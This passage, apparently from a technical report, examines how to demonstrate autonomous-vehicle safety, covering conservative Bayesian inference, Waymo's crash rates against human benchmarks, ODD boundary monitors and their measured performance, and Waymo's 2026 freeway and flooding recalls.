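A less crude way to carry evidence forward is to turn it into a starting belief and update that belief with new miles. Ordinary Bayesian statistics requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. With few or no failures in the data, the result depends heavily on details of the prior that nobody can justify. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the least confidence in the system.

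Suppose a maker wants to show that a new release has fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles. From the previous release's record and the tests of the new one, an assessor is 90% confident that the rate is at most one per billion, and has no view about the other 10%. The most pessimistic prior puts the 90% at exactly one per billion. It puts the 10% just above one per 100 million, where the system would miss the target but would be as hard as possible to catch. After m hundred million miles without a fatal crash, the confidence that the release meets the target is

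0.9·e^(−0.1m) / (0.9·e^(−0.1m) + 0.1·e^(−m))

With m = 1 this comes to 95.7%. The miles needed to reach 95% depend strongly on where the assessor starts.

| Starting confidence in one per billion | Clean miles needed for 95% confidence in the target |
|---|---|
| 50% | 327 million |
| 75% | 205 million |
| 90% | 83 million |
| 95% | None |

The method can therefore be used to calculate how much more driving a change requires. If moving to a new city reduces the assessor's confidence from 90% to 75%, the maker needs another 122 million miles. The result can depend heavily on the assessor's starting confidence, since one who begins at 95% needs no driving at all. Littlewood and Strigini insist that strong prior beliefs need a scientific foundation. In their example, someone who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but will test for only a thousand must essentially believe in the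 million-hour figure from the start.

Statisticians first developed the method for systems such as nuclear reactor protection, where testers expect no failures. The 2019 road-testing paper and its successor, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), extended it to records with a few failures. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) dropped the assumption that each test is independent of the last, which matters because a car may fail repeatedly on the same difficult street.

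Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe further extensions that carry evidence across a software change, some of which assume that the change was an improvement. A log may record that a car's safety monitor made a mistake but not whether it braked needlessly or missed a hazard. Salako and Muhammad found that such data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use it conservatively. A regulator who wants to count past miles as evidence therefore has to specify what companies must record while driving them.

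### Waymo's miles and crash rates

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had travelled 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares their crash rates on surface streets with those of people driving in the same areas, and counts every crash regardless of fault.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
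| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The company also reports 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 86% fewer with cyclists. The reduction is smaller, at 48%, for rear-end injury crashes, which make up nearly half of the injury crashes that Waymo's cars still have.

The 95% figure rests on few crashes. Waymo says it represents 55 fewer crashes, which implies its cars had about three where average drivers would have had 58. A count of three is compatible with a long-run average anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could lie between about 85% and 99%, which is large even at the low end. Showing that the cars crash much less often than people do takes far fewer miles than showing that they almost never crash.

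### Matching the human benchmark

A fair comparison needs human drivers on similar roads. Waymo uses police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles on non-freeway roads. It then weights each part of a city by how much its own cars drive there. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues used this weighting for 56.7 million miles of Waymo driving in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*.

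Suppose human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles downtown and one in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their citywide rate is 1.6. If robotaxis do 70% of their driving downtown, the human benchmark matched to that mix is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.1. A robotaxi rate of 2 would look worse than human driving if compared with the citywide rate, but better if compared with the matched benchmark.

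Waymo also adjusts its human benchmark for injury crashes that people do not report to the police, which federal researchers estimate at 32% of the total. If police learn of only 68 in every 100, the adjustment raises the human rate by almost half. Without it, Waymo's 82% reduction would be about 74%, so its crash rate would still be well below the human rate.

Waymo's matching cannot account for time of day because mileage estimates are annual averages, even though crash rates are higher late at night. Waymo also pools all its software releases, because splitting the data would leave too few crashes to compare. The published rates therefore describe the service's average performance to date, weighted towards recent years when the fleet was larger. A recent release could be worse than that average without noticeably changing it.

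### What independent analysts found

Teoh and colleagues approached the reporting problem differently, by reading the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judging whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each one. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. That rate, 1.28 per million miles, was 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 (95% interval, 60% to 75%). The injury crash rate was 81% lower. The broad agreement between two different methods is the best reason to believe that Waymo's cars crash less than people do on these streets.

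The methods' results differ more for San Francisco. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there, while the rates in the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues imply 76% fewer, and only 35% fewer crashes of all kinds. Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, about five times the IIHS study's 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains a small part of this gap. Much of the rest probably arises because Waymo weights its benchmark towards busy streets, while the IIHS study used the whole urban area. The weighting is reasonable, but the size of the claimed benefit depends heavily on it. Streetsblog's *Report: Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that the smaller reduction in San Francisco may also reflect inconsistency in which crashes count as reportable.

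Streetsblog considers average human driving too low a standard. Teoh and colleagues agree that beating it does not make a service "safe", because the average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. In some internal tests, Waymo compares its cars with a sober, attentive driver, but nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover, so Waymo cannot calculate their crash rate. The average driver is the right comparison for a city deciding whether robotaxis will reduce injuries, because robotaxis would replace average drivers. That comparison does not show whether the maker could reasonably have prevented a particular kind of crash.

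Empty cars also lower the injury figures, because they have no occupants to hurt. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS sample. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes that set off its own cars' airbags are down 95%. That is a good answer for severe crashes, but occupancy could still explain some of the difference in minor injuries.

*IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that the insurance trade association NAMIC is asking for credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of losses before insurers price automated miles differently. Waymo cites a study of 25 million miles, led by the reinsurer Swiss Re, that found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers. Waymo collaborated on the study, so it does not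 fully meet a demand for independent data.

These results cover only Waymo, because no other company publishes enough mileage to calculate a rate. IIHS president David Harkey said in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the federal reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. California has closed part of the gap. It now requires companies with testing or deployment permits to report their total miles, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

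### Deaths, freeways and rare events

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, and says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant one. By the 3/n rule, and using the IIHS study's human rate of one fatal crash per 45 million miles, Waymo would need about 136 million miles for a significant result if its cars had been in no fatal crash, 215 million if they had been in one, and 286 million if they had been in two. These figures include crashes that another driver caused. Waymo has driven 271 million miles, so a comparison has only just become possible, and one more fatal crash could change its result. The IIHS study found no deaths in 50 million miles, which was weak evidence because average drivers would have had only about one fatal crash over that distance.

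Neither comparison includes freeways. Teoh and colleagues found that 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happened on interstates and freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not use during the study period. Waymo has since driven on freeways but says its mileage there is too limited to report separately. The surface-street record cannot substitute for freeway data, because the speeds and typical crashes are different.

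Large mileage totals also overstate the evidence about events that affect a whole fleet at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped in the road because the traffic signals had gone out. A thousand cars driving in one city on an ordinary day add many miles to the total, but only one day of evidence about how often power cuts happen. For such events, the number of days and cities matters more than the number of miles.

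### Simulation and accelerated testing

If the road provides too few rare events, developers can simulate them on a computer. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that handles one input a day could reach the aviation standard after about 16 months of testing if each test takes a tenth of a second. A flight control system that handles ten inputs a second would still need over a million years. Developers can use more computers, but they also have to check whether each output was correct, which may take longer than producing it.

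For cars, the usual method is to simulate dangerous situations far more often than they occur, then correct for their true frequency. Suppose a child runs in front of a car once in a million miles. A developer who simulates 100,000 such encounters has tested as many as the car would meet in 100 billion miles. If the car hits the child in 20 of them, the estimated rate is one such collision per five billion miles.

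Simulation can produce many more encounters, but it does not show how often they happen on real roads or what they look like there. If children run out ten times as often as assumed, the true rate is one collision per 500 million miles. If real cameras lose sight of children against low sun and the simulated ones do not, the estimate could be wrong by any amount. The estimate also leaves out any situation that nobody thought to simulate, however often it kills people on the road. Covering more of the operational design domain (ODD) helps developers find failures, but does not show how frequent they are.

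Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged in 2011 that cheap computing had removed much of the old limit on test hours. The main doubt is then whether the simulator and the program that judges each result are correct. If there is a 5% chance that the simulator hides a serious fault, even a trillion miles in that simulator cannot raise confidence in the car much above 95%. Salako and Muhammad cite a call for a firmer statistical basis for claims about a simulator's realism and for decisions on when to stop testing.

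Developers can check a simulator by comparing its predictions with road data on events common enough to count, such as hard braking and minor collisions. A simulator that fails this check is useless for safety claims. Passing it justifies trusting the simulator for common events, but Butler and Finelli saw little reason to assume that a model accurate at moderate failure rates stays accurate at extremely low ones.

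Waymo studied fatal crashes by reconstructing real ones from Chandler, Arizona, and simulating its own software in them. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about which human errors the software would avoid, because the simulations are based on real fatal crashes. But the sample includes only situations in which a human driver crashed, so it can't be used to estimate how many fatal crashes the software would cause in situations that people handle without difficulty.

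## Whether a system can recognise the limits of its envelope

A ban on driving in snow spares the maker from collecting evidence about snow only if the car stays out of snow or detects it promptly when the weather changes during a trip. Someone therefore has to verify the system that detects snow. If that is as hard as verifying that the car drives safely in snow, the ban doesn't reduce the work.

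*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem for automated lorries that run between depots on motorways and are not allowed to drive in heavy snowfall. It describes exits from the operational design domain (ODD) as "inevitable" in open traffic. To argue that an exit creates no unreasonable risk, the maker has to show that the lorry classifies current conditions correctly, recognises when they fall outside the ODD, and then stops. Comparing conditions with the ODD is easy once the lorry has classified them correctly, so most of the difficulty lies in the classification.

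Loba and colleagues suggest that the maker track how often the lorries miss heavy snowfall in service, and narrow the ODD or change the sensors if the rate is too high. But the lorries can't count the snowfalls they fail to detect, so the maker would need another record to compare against, such as weather radar.

### Maps, outside feeds and the system's own perception

How hard a boundary is to verify depends mainly on how the system detects it.

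| Means of detection | Examples | Typical failure | What the maker must verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map and position | Freeways, city limits, tram lines | Outdated map, position error | Positioning and map updates |
| Outside feed | Storm warnings, planned road closures | Late or coarse information | The feed's accuracy and delay |
| The system's own perception | Unplanned work zones, glare, patches of fog | A dangerous scene that the network treats as normal | Usually a learned detector |

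Engineers can check a map boundary by conventional means. A positioning error might locate a car on a service road when it is on the freeway beside it, but engineers can measure such errors and add a margin. An outside weather feed is less precise, since a station ten kilometres away may report clear air while fog fills a dip in the road. The car can at least detect a lost connection and treat the road as closed until the feed returns, whereas a camera that fails to register thin fog gives no such warning.

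Work zones show why perception is the hard case. *WorkDrive* (2026) describes how cones, barrels and arrow boards change where a car can drive, so the assumptions of routine driving fail. Crews announce some work zones in advance, but a burst water main can create one in minutes. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) adds that most existing systems look for work zones one image at a time and do not distinguish approaching a zone from entering, crossing or leaving it. A car that recognises a work zone only after entering it has already left its ODD.

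To verify a work-zone detector, the maker would need a specification of a work zone, which is no easier to write than one of a pedestrian. The restriction was supposed to avoid this problem, but the detector reintroduces it. Christensen and colleagues left neural-network detectors out of their work on ODDs for a similar reason, pointing out that a learned detector needs its own training and assurance, which would require another ODD.

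Detecting fog is still easier than driving in it. The detector gives only a yes or a no, and its maker can set it to report fog when in doubt. A car can also calculate some boundaries instead of detecting them. For example, it could work out the sun's position from the date, time and place, and avoid streets that face a low sun without detecting glare. But it would then avoid those streets on cloudy days too, and the calculation would not help with glare from headlights or reflections from a wet road.

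### Glare and Tesla's cameras

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised) or FSD, has to detect its limits through the same cameras it uses to drive. Tesla began to replace radar with cameras alone in mid-2021, and it added software to detect poor visibility and warn the driver, who remains responsible for the car. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a filing by the US road safety regulator, lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the regulator reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions such as glare, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash.

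In the crashes that came to light through Tesla's responses, FSD had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Poor visibility probably caused the driving software and the warning software to fail together. A monitor that shares sensors with the system it checks is weaker because the same conditions can make both fail. Tesla found that an update to the warning software might have affected three of the nine crashes.

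NHTSA (2026) has since opened an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, requests a list of the conditions in which FSD recognises poor visibility and keeps driving, those in which it hands control back, and those it cannot recognise. Tesla can include in the last group only the conditions it already knows about. The letter also asks how long FSD takes to recognise an obstruction after it comes into view, and how long from then to the alert and to disengagement. Any regulator could put these questions to the maker of a restricted system.

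The investigation is still open. The nine crashes are not enough to calculate a miss rate without a count of how often FSD encountered glare and warned the driver in time. Limits in Tesla's data and labelling may also have led to under-reporting of crashes.

### How missed exits add up

A restricted system "leaks" risk whenever it leaves its ODD undetected. The size of the leak is

harm per hour = exits per hour × chance of missing an exit × chance of harm after a miss

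Suppose a system leaves its ODD once per 1,000 hours, misses 5% of these exits, and causes a serious accident after 1% of the misses. The accident rate is then 0.001 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0000005 per hour, or five accidents in ten million hours. That is 500 times aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, even if the system never fails inside its ODD.

The comparison is less extreme for a car. At 25 miles per hour, the human rate of one fatal crash per 45 million miles on city streets is one per 1.8 million hours. If the accidents in the example were fatal, the leak alone would cause one per two million hours, so a robotaxi that drove perfectly inside its ODD would be barely safer than an average driver.

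To meet the aviation target with the same exit rate and chance of harm, the system could miss only one exit in 10,000. By the 3/n rule, showing this takes 30,000 exits without a miss, or 30 million hours of ordinary operation. Demonstrating the target directly would take three billion hours, so the restriction cuts the evidence needed by a factor of 100. Developers can also stage exits on a test track, although staged fog may not resemble real fog. ROADWork, which *WorkDrive* describes as the first large benchmark for work zones, contains 4,375 videos from 18 cities. A detector that recognised the work zone in every video would have shown a miss rate below about one in 1,460, if each video counts as an independent test.

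The saving depends on the 1% figure, which must be based on exits the system missed. Suppose a car handles most fog safely, but its detector fails mainly in the rare fog that also hides other vehicles. Harm might then follow 1% of all exits but 20% of missed ones, so missed exits would cause 20 times as much harm as an estimate based on all exits would predict. The Tesla crashes give reason to expect this pattern.

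### Four kinds of monitor

The most direct monitor is a range check, which compares measured conditions with the limits in the ODD. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) gives such limits for an automated parking system. It grades fog by visibility, from over 1,610 metres in the mildest class to under 60 metres in the worst, and classes rain as heavy from 0.77 centimetres an hour. It combines these measurements with the object detector's uncertainty to estimate how far to trust the detector at that moment. Engineers can verify the rules in a range check as they would any other software, but the check depends on accurate measurements and covers only the parameters in the ODD.

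Out-of-distribution detection flags inputs that are unlike the training data, so nobody has to list every condition in advance. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses road signs to explain the gaps this detection might fill. A Chinese sign is outside the operational design domain (ODD) of a car built for Europe, while a rare European sign is inside it but may have too few examples in the training data. The network may also have failed to learn a sign that was in the data because of how it was trained. A check that weather and location are within range would not catch any of these cases.

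One common method compares a network's features, the internal numbers by which it represents an image, with those recorded from the training images. A monitor raises an alarm when a new image's features are far from all of the recorded ones. But a network learns only the features that its task requires. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. Training had not required it to tell dogs from cats, so the two had very similar features. A standard distance measure separated the dogs from the familiar images with a score of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

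Li and colleagues also trained a classifier on features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage no real monitor has. The classifier still could not clearly separate the two on the harder data sets, so the features lacked the information and no better distance measure would recover it. In networks where the information was present, keeping only the most useful features raised the score by over ten percentage points on average. The most useful features depended on the kind of unfamiliar image, which a developer does not know in advance.

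Uncertainty estimates use a network's confidence in its output, or the disagreement among several networks trained for the same task. They work when an unfamiliar input lowers that confidence or increases that disagreement. But a network trained only on cars and trucks may label a dog as a truck with high confidence, and may assign low confidence to an ordinary vehicle that looks a little like both. Li and colleagues argue that larger models and ensembles do not remove this mismatch, because uncertainty about which label is right differs from uncertainty about whether any label applies.

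Consistency checks compare sources that should agree. If lidar detects a solid object 15 metres ahead and the camera network detects an empty road, something is wrong, whether or not the scene resembles the training data. A monitor can also compare successive images, since a pedestrian who disappears for only a tenth of a second indicates a detection error. These checks are good at finding faults that affect one source, but they often miss fog or glare that affects every source at once.

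### Measured performance

Dario and colleagues tested three monitors on their runway-finding network, using 2,212 synthetic images of runways not used in training. A range check compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the ODD. An out-of-distribution monitor rejected images with unusual brightness, colour saturation, detail or number of edges. A model-scope monitor looked for signs that the network itself was failing by comparing values in its last layer with those recorded during correct detections. The network was wrong on 20.2% of the images under a strict standard that required a close match to the runway's true outline.

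| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Range check | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Model-scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Together, the monitors rejected 41% of the 2,212 images and caught 48% of the network's errors. Rejecting 41% of the images at random would have caught 41% of the errors. The network was still wrong on 17.7% of the images the monitors accepted. The model-scope monitor caught the most errors relative to the number of images it rejected, catching a fifth of the errors while rejecting about a tenth of the images. The range check and the out-of-distribution monitor did hardly better than chance.

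The out-of-distribution monitor was more useful on degraded images. In the thickest simulated fog it caught 96% of the network's errors by rejecting 95% of all images, which is reasonable for a system that should not land in thick fog. In light fog it caught only 37% of the errors. With medium frosted-glass blur it missed 85% of them, and the network was wrong on 39% of the images with that blur. The monitor's miss rate depended heavily on the degradation, so a developer who tested only thick fog would have greatly overestimated it.

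The monitors were deliberately simple, and a landing aircraft could combine evidence from many successive images. Even so, Dario and colleagues judge that monitors with this many false alarms are not ready for safety-critical use.

Training a monitor on the network's own failures works better, at least on familiar kinds of image. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) tested this on everyday photographs with a widely used detector that found 64.3% of the people in them. Their monitor compares the detector's internal features with those of a large general-purpose vision network and raises an alarm when they diverge. With each monitor set to a 5% false-alarm rate, the detector found about 65% of the people in the images accepted by three standard out-of-distribution methods, and 84.5% of those in the images accepted by the new monitor.

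The detector still missed about one person in six in images that the monitor had passed as safe. Because the monitor learns from known failures, it is least helpful with unknown ones, which are the main reason for having it. Its advantage over the three standard methods shrank on unfamiliar images. In rain, snow and fog it reached 71.4%, against 67% to 68% for the standard methods, and on sketches two of them beat it.

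*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, 2026) compared monitors that use a network's internal values with monitors that use only its output. The output-only monitors had a higher AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen failure a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen success. They scored 0.825 against 0.780 for a network that maps lanes, and 0.924 against 0.868 for a network that plans the car's path. A regulator or outside assessor could therefore build a useful monitor without access to the internal values of a supplier's network.

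### Missed exits and needless stops

An engineer cannot tell from an AUROC of 0.924 how often the car would stop, because that also depends on the monitor's alarm threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more exits from the envelope but causes more false alarms. Researchers therefore often report the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the anomalies. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) explains that a detector that has learned nothing has a false-alarm rate of about 95% at that threshold, because it has to flag nearly everything.

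Because exits from the envelope are rare, a monitor with a seemingly low false-alarm rate may still be useless. A monitor that checks once a second makes 3.6 million checks in 1,000 hours. If the system leaves its envelope once in that time and 5% of the checks raise false alarms, the monitor produces about 180,000 false alarms for one real exit.

The usual remedy is to wait for several alarms in a row. If the car stops only after three consecutive alarms, and false alarms are independent, needless stops fall to about one every 2.3 hours. But the car also reacts two seconds later, by which time it has travelled another 20 metres at 10 metres per second. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) formalises this trade-off as the worst-case average delay in detecting a change against the average time between false alarms. In practice,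 waiting prevents fewer needless stops than in this example, because successive images look alike and an error in one tends to recur in the next.

Needless stops can be dangerous as well as a nuisance, because stopping is not always safe. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports two fatal US crashes in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. The crashes show that a stationary car can be dangerous, but Tesla redacted the reasons from its reports, so it is not known whether a false alarm stopped either car.

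Suppose one needless stop in 100,000 leads to a serious accident. At one stop every 2.3 hours, these stops would cause about four accidents per million hours, over eight times the leak from missed exits in the earlier example, so the monitor would have made the car more dangerous. The best threshold also depends on the road. If one missed exit in 100 causes harm, it is worth accepting up to 1,000 needless stops to catch one more exit from the envelope on a road where one stop in 100,000 causes harm, but only ten on a freeway where one in 1,000 does.

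A car can avoid part of this dilemma by responding in stages. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) cites research in which the timing and manner of a stop changed the safety outcome, and other work that links ODD monitoring to reduced driving modes. A weak warning might lead the car to slow down or take the next freeway exit, and only a strong one would make it stop where it is. Slowing down does little harm if the warning is false, so the maker can set a low threshold for it.

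### Deriving the boundary from data

Even a perfect range check can enforce only the limits that someone has written down. *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (2020) gives a reason to expect any ODD to omit some limits. An ODD treats an open world, in which almost anything can happen at any time, as a closed one governed by a list of assumptions, and some assumptions will be false or missing from the list. A car designed for every possibility might avoid this problem, but it would have to drive too cautiously to be of much use.

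The method that Christensen and colleagues propose for computing an ODD from recorded data gives each recorded condition i a score αᵢ(x), which is 1 at that condition and falls towards 0 as a new condition x moves away from it. The scores combine into

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) · (1 − α₂(x)) · … · (1 − α_N(x))

If two records give a new condition scores of 0.6 and 0.5, and the rest give zero, the total is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The condition counts as inside the ODD if the total reaches a threshold. Developers use held-out records to set the threshold so that only a chosen share of normal conditions, such as 10%, falls outside. Records in dense regions influence a wider range of conditions than isolated ones do. Developers can also add conditions known to be outside the ODD, which reduces the influence of nearby records.

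Tests of the method used two experimental collision-avoidance systems whose true ODDs were known. The vertical system had 622,110 recorded conditions and the horizontal one had 385,925. More than 99% of the test conditions that the method accepted were inside the true ODD. But it accepted only 59% of the valid conditions for the vertical system and 46% for the horizontal one, because the records did not cover large parts of the ODD. A monitor built this way would accept few conditions outside the ODD but raise many needless alarms inside it.

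In another test, the researchers removed one region from the vertical system's data and treated it as forbidden. A simple convex shape drawn around the remaining data wrongly included 54.7% of the test points from that region, while the new method included 4.2%. Adding examples from the forbidden region cut the new method's figure to 0.55%. At that miss rate, the leak in the earlier example would drop from 500 times the aviation target to 55 times. But the improvement required someone to know about the region in advance, and the inputs were altitudes, speeds and times that instruments can measure, not camera images.

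Data can show how known parameters depend on one another, but it cannot reveal a parameter that nobody recorded, such as smoke in the earlier example. Christensen and colleagues also warn that their method finds where data is dense, which is not necessarily where operation is safe. If a fleet often drives too fast on wet roads, the method includes that behaviour in the fleet's ODD.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance avoid the second problem by having a program derive rules from simulated runs that record whether the car stayed safe. Some of the rules are odd. Above 57 kilometres per hour in heavy rain, they permit operation when the fog value is below about 2,615 but forbid it when the value is higher. Elsewhere, the paper gives fog as visibility in metres, so the car could drive in thicker fog but not in clearer air. This is probably an accident of the simulated data. An engineer can spot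 it in a list of seven rules, but would have little chance of finding a similar mistake in a boundary defined by 622,110 data points.

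## How restrictions on Waymo's robotaxis worked and failed in 2026

Waymo's recalls in 2026 are evidence of how several kinds of operating limit worked in a single working fleet. Some limits relied on maps or weather data, and others relied on the cars to recognise a closed road. In an American recall, the maker reports the defect and its remedy to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, but the car need not go to a workshop. Waymo owns all its robotaxis, so its remedy can be a software update or a change to where the cars may drive.

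### A flooded road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. Waymo described the defect as a tendency to slow but not stop for such water on faster roads.

That same day, Waymo barred its cars from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. It applied the restriction to all 3,791 affected vehicles within the day, using weather-related controls and map changes. Four days later, its Safety Board decided on a recall. Waymo was still developing a permanent fix when it filed the report on 6 May, and NHTSA told it to submit an amended report describing one.

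Scope restriction worked well here. Waymo reduced the danger without first having to find the cause or write and test new software, and it acted after a single event in which nobody was on board.

The car had already detected the water, and the fault was in what the software did next, so a better flood detector would not have helped. The earlier formula for risk leaking from an operational design domain (ODD) counts only the times a car leaves its ODD without detecting it. It therefore omits cars that notice a flood and drive into it, which is no safer than missing the flood. Waymo's limit reduced only the number of floods its cars would meet. If they had been meeting one in every 100,000 hours and the limit removed 95% of these, they would still meet one in every two million hours and respond just as badly. Weather controls also would not keep cars away from flooding caused by a burst water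 main on a dry day.

### Freeway work zones in April and May

Waymo also missed an opportunity to act without delay before the freeway recall. One car drove past ramp closure signs into a freeway work zone in Phoenix on 11 April, and five more did so on 19 April. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), its Field Safety Committee first met about these events on 20 April, nine days after the first entry. The committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how the cars recognize and respond to closures.

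Road crews had planned all six Phoenix closures in advance, so a complete and current list of closures could have kept the cars away without relying on their software to interpret signs.

On 18 May, seven Waymo cars already on a freeway in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking off closed lanes and into a construction zone. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the work zone, had given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a ride that month in which a San Francisco couple's robotaxi accelerated through a freeway work zone with police in pursuit.

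The April measures had either not covered the Bay Area or not addressed this way of entering a closure. A company can fix the problem that last let its cars leave the ODD and still know little about the other ways they could leave it.

Waymo's committee met on 19 May and restricted freeway driving again, this time until the company had found and addressed the root causes. The Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on a recall a week later. According to the amended filing that NHTSA received on 2 July, Waymo began installing new software on 16 June, began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) dates the return to freeways to late July. Both dates could be right if freeway service resumed gradually, but the June date is more reliable because Waymo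 gave it to the regulator in a legally required report.

The new software was supposed to recognise work zones better and rank them above other freeway hazards. It also made a car slow down when it detected that it might be inside a work zone, and improved its response to emergency vehicles there. Waymo also improved its identification of planned closures and expanded the role of remote assistance, in which an employee advises the car from elsewhere without steering it.

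Slowing down inside a work zone is useful because the car may not always stay out of one. A car that slows from 65 to 25 mph has only about 15% of its original kinetic energy. Waymo was in effect planning for some missed closures, which was sensible, but the decision to reopen the freeways still depended on misses being rare.

### The November entries and California's order

Closed-lane incidents continued after Waymo tried to keep its cars away from closed freeway lanes. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, citing the documents for the next recall, reports eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November. According to Wilkins, Waymo made an update on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Rivers reports three more incidents on 9 November, when Waymo cars drove into coned-off lanes.

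California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) cited two incidents. In one, three cars entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. In the other, a car on Interstate 280 tried to pass police vehicles running a "traffic break", in which officers hold back the traffic behind them. According to Rivers, the car briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates these incidents to 5 and 6 November. But KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, published on 17 November, places both in the previous week, which fits the recall documents, where three entries into closures are dated 9 November. Either one set of dates is wrong or three cars entered closures on two separate days. The later date matters more for judging Waymo's measures, because any entry on 9 November came after the update.

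On 11 November the DMV changed Waymo's permits to bar driverless service and driverless testing on every freeway in the state. It called the company's freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering zones where people were working. The DMV noted that they had done so despite the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May incidents.

The order applied only in California, but Waymo then suspended freeway driving everywhere. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the five areas where Waymo had used freeways: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. In the last three, the limit was Waymo's own decision.

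On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls. The first covers closed freeway lanes, and its interim remedy is to stay off freeways. Waymo was still working on a permanent fix at the end of the month, according to Rivers. The second covers junctions where a police officer or other emergency worker directs traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions and something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had already finished updating the software for that fault on 6 November.

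The number of vehicles differs between recalls mainly because the fleet was growing and some recalls covered only one generation of the driving system.

| Recall | Filed | Vehicles | Driving system |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | 10 December 2025 | 3,067 | 5th generation |
| Flooded roads | 6 May 2026 | 3,791 | 5th and 6th generations |
| Freeway work zones | 17 June 2026 | 3,871 | 5th generation |
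| Closed freeway lanes | 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | 5th and 6th generations |
| Manual traffic control | 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | 5th and 6th generations |

The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites one early report that 3,871 vehicles were covered by the November recalls. That is the same as the June figure, so the reporter probably carried it over. Rivers's figure of 4,488 is consistent with recalls that include the newer cars.

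### School buses and a fix without a restriction

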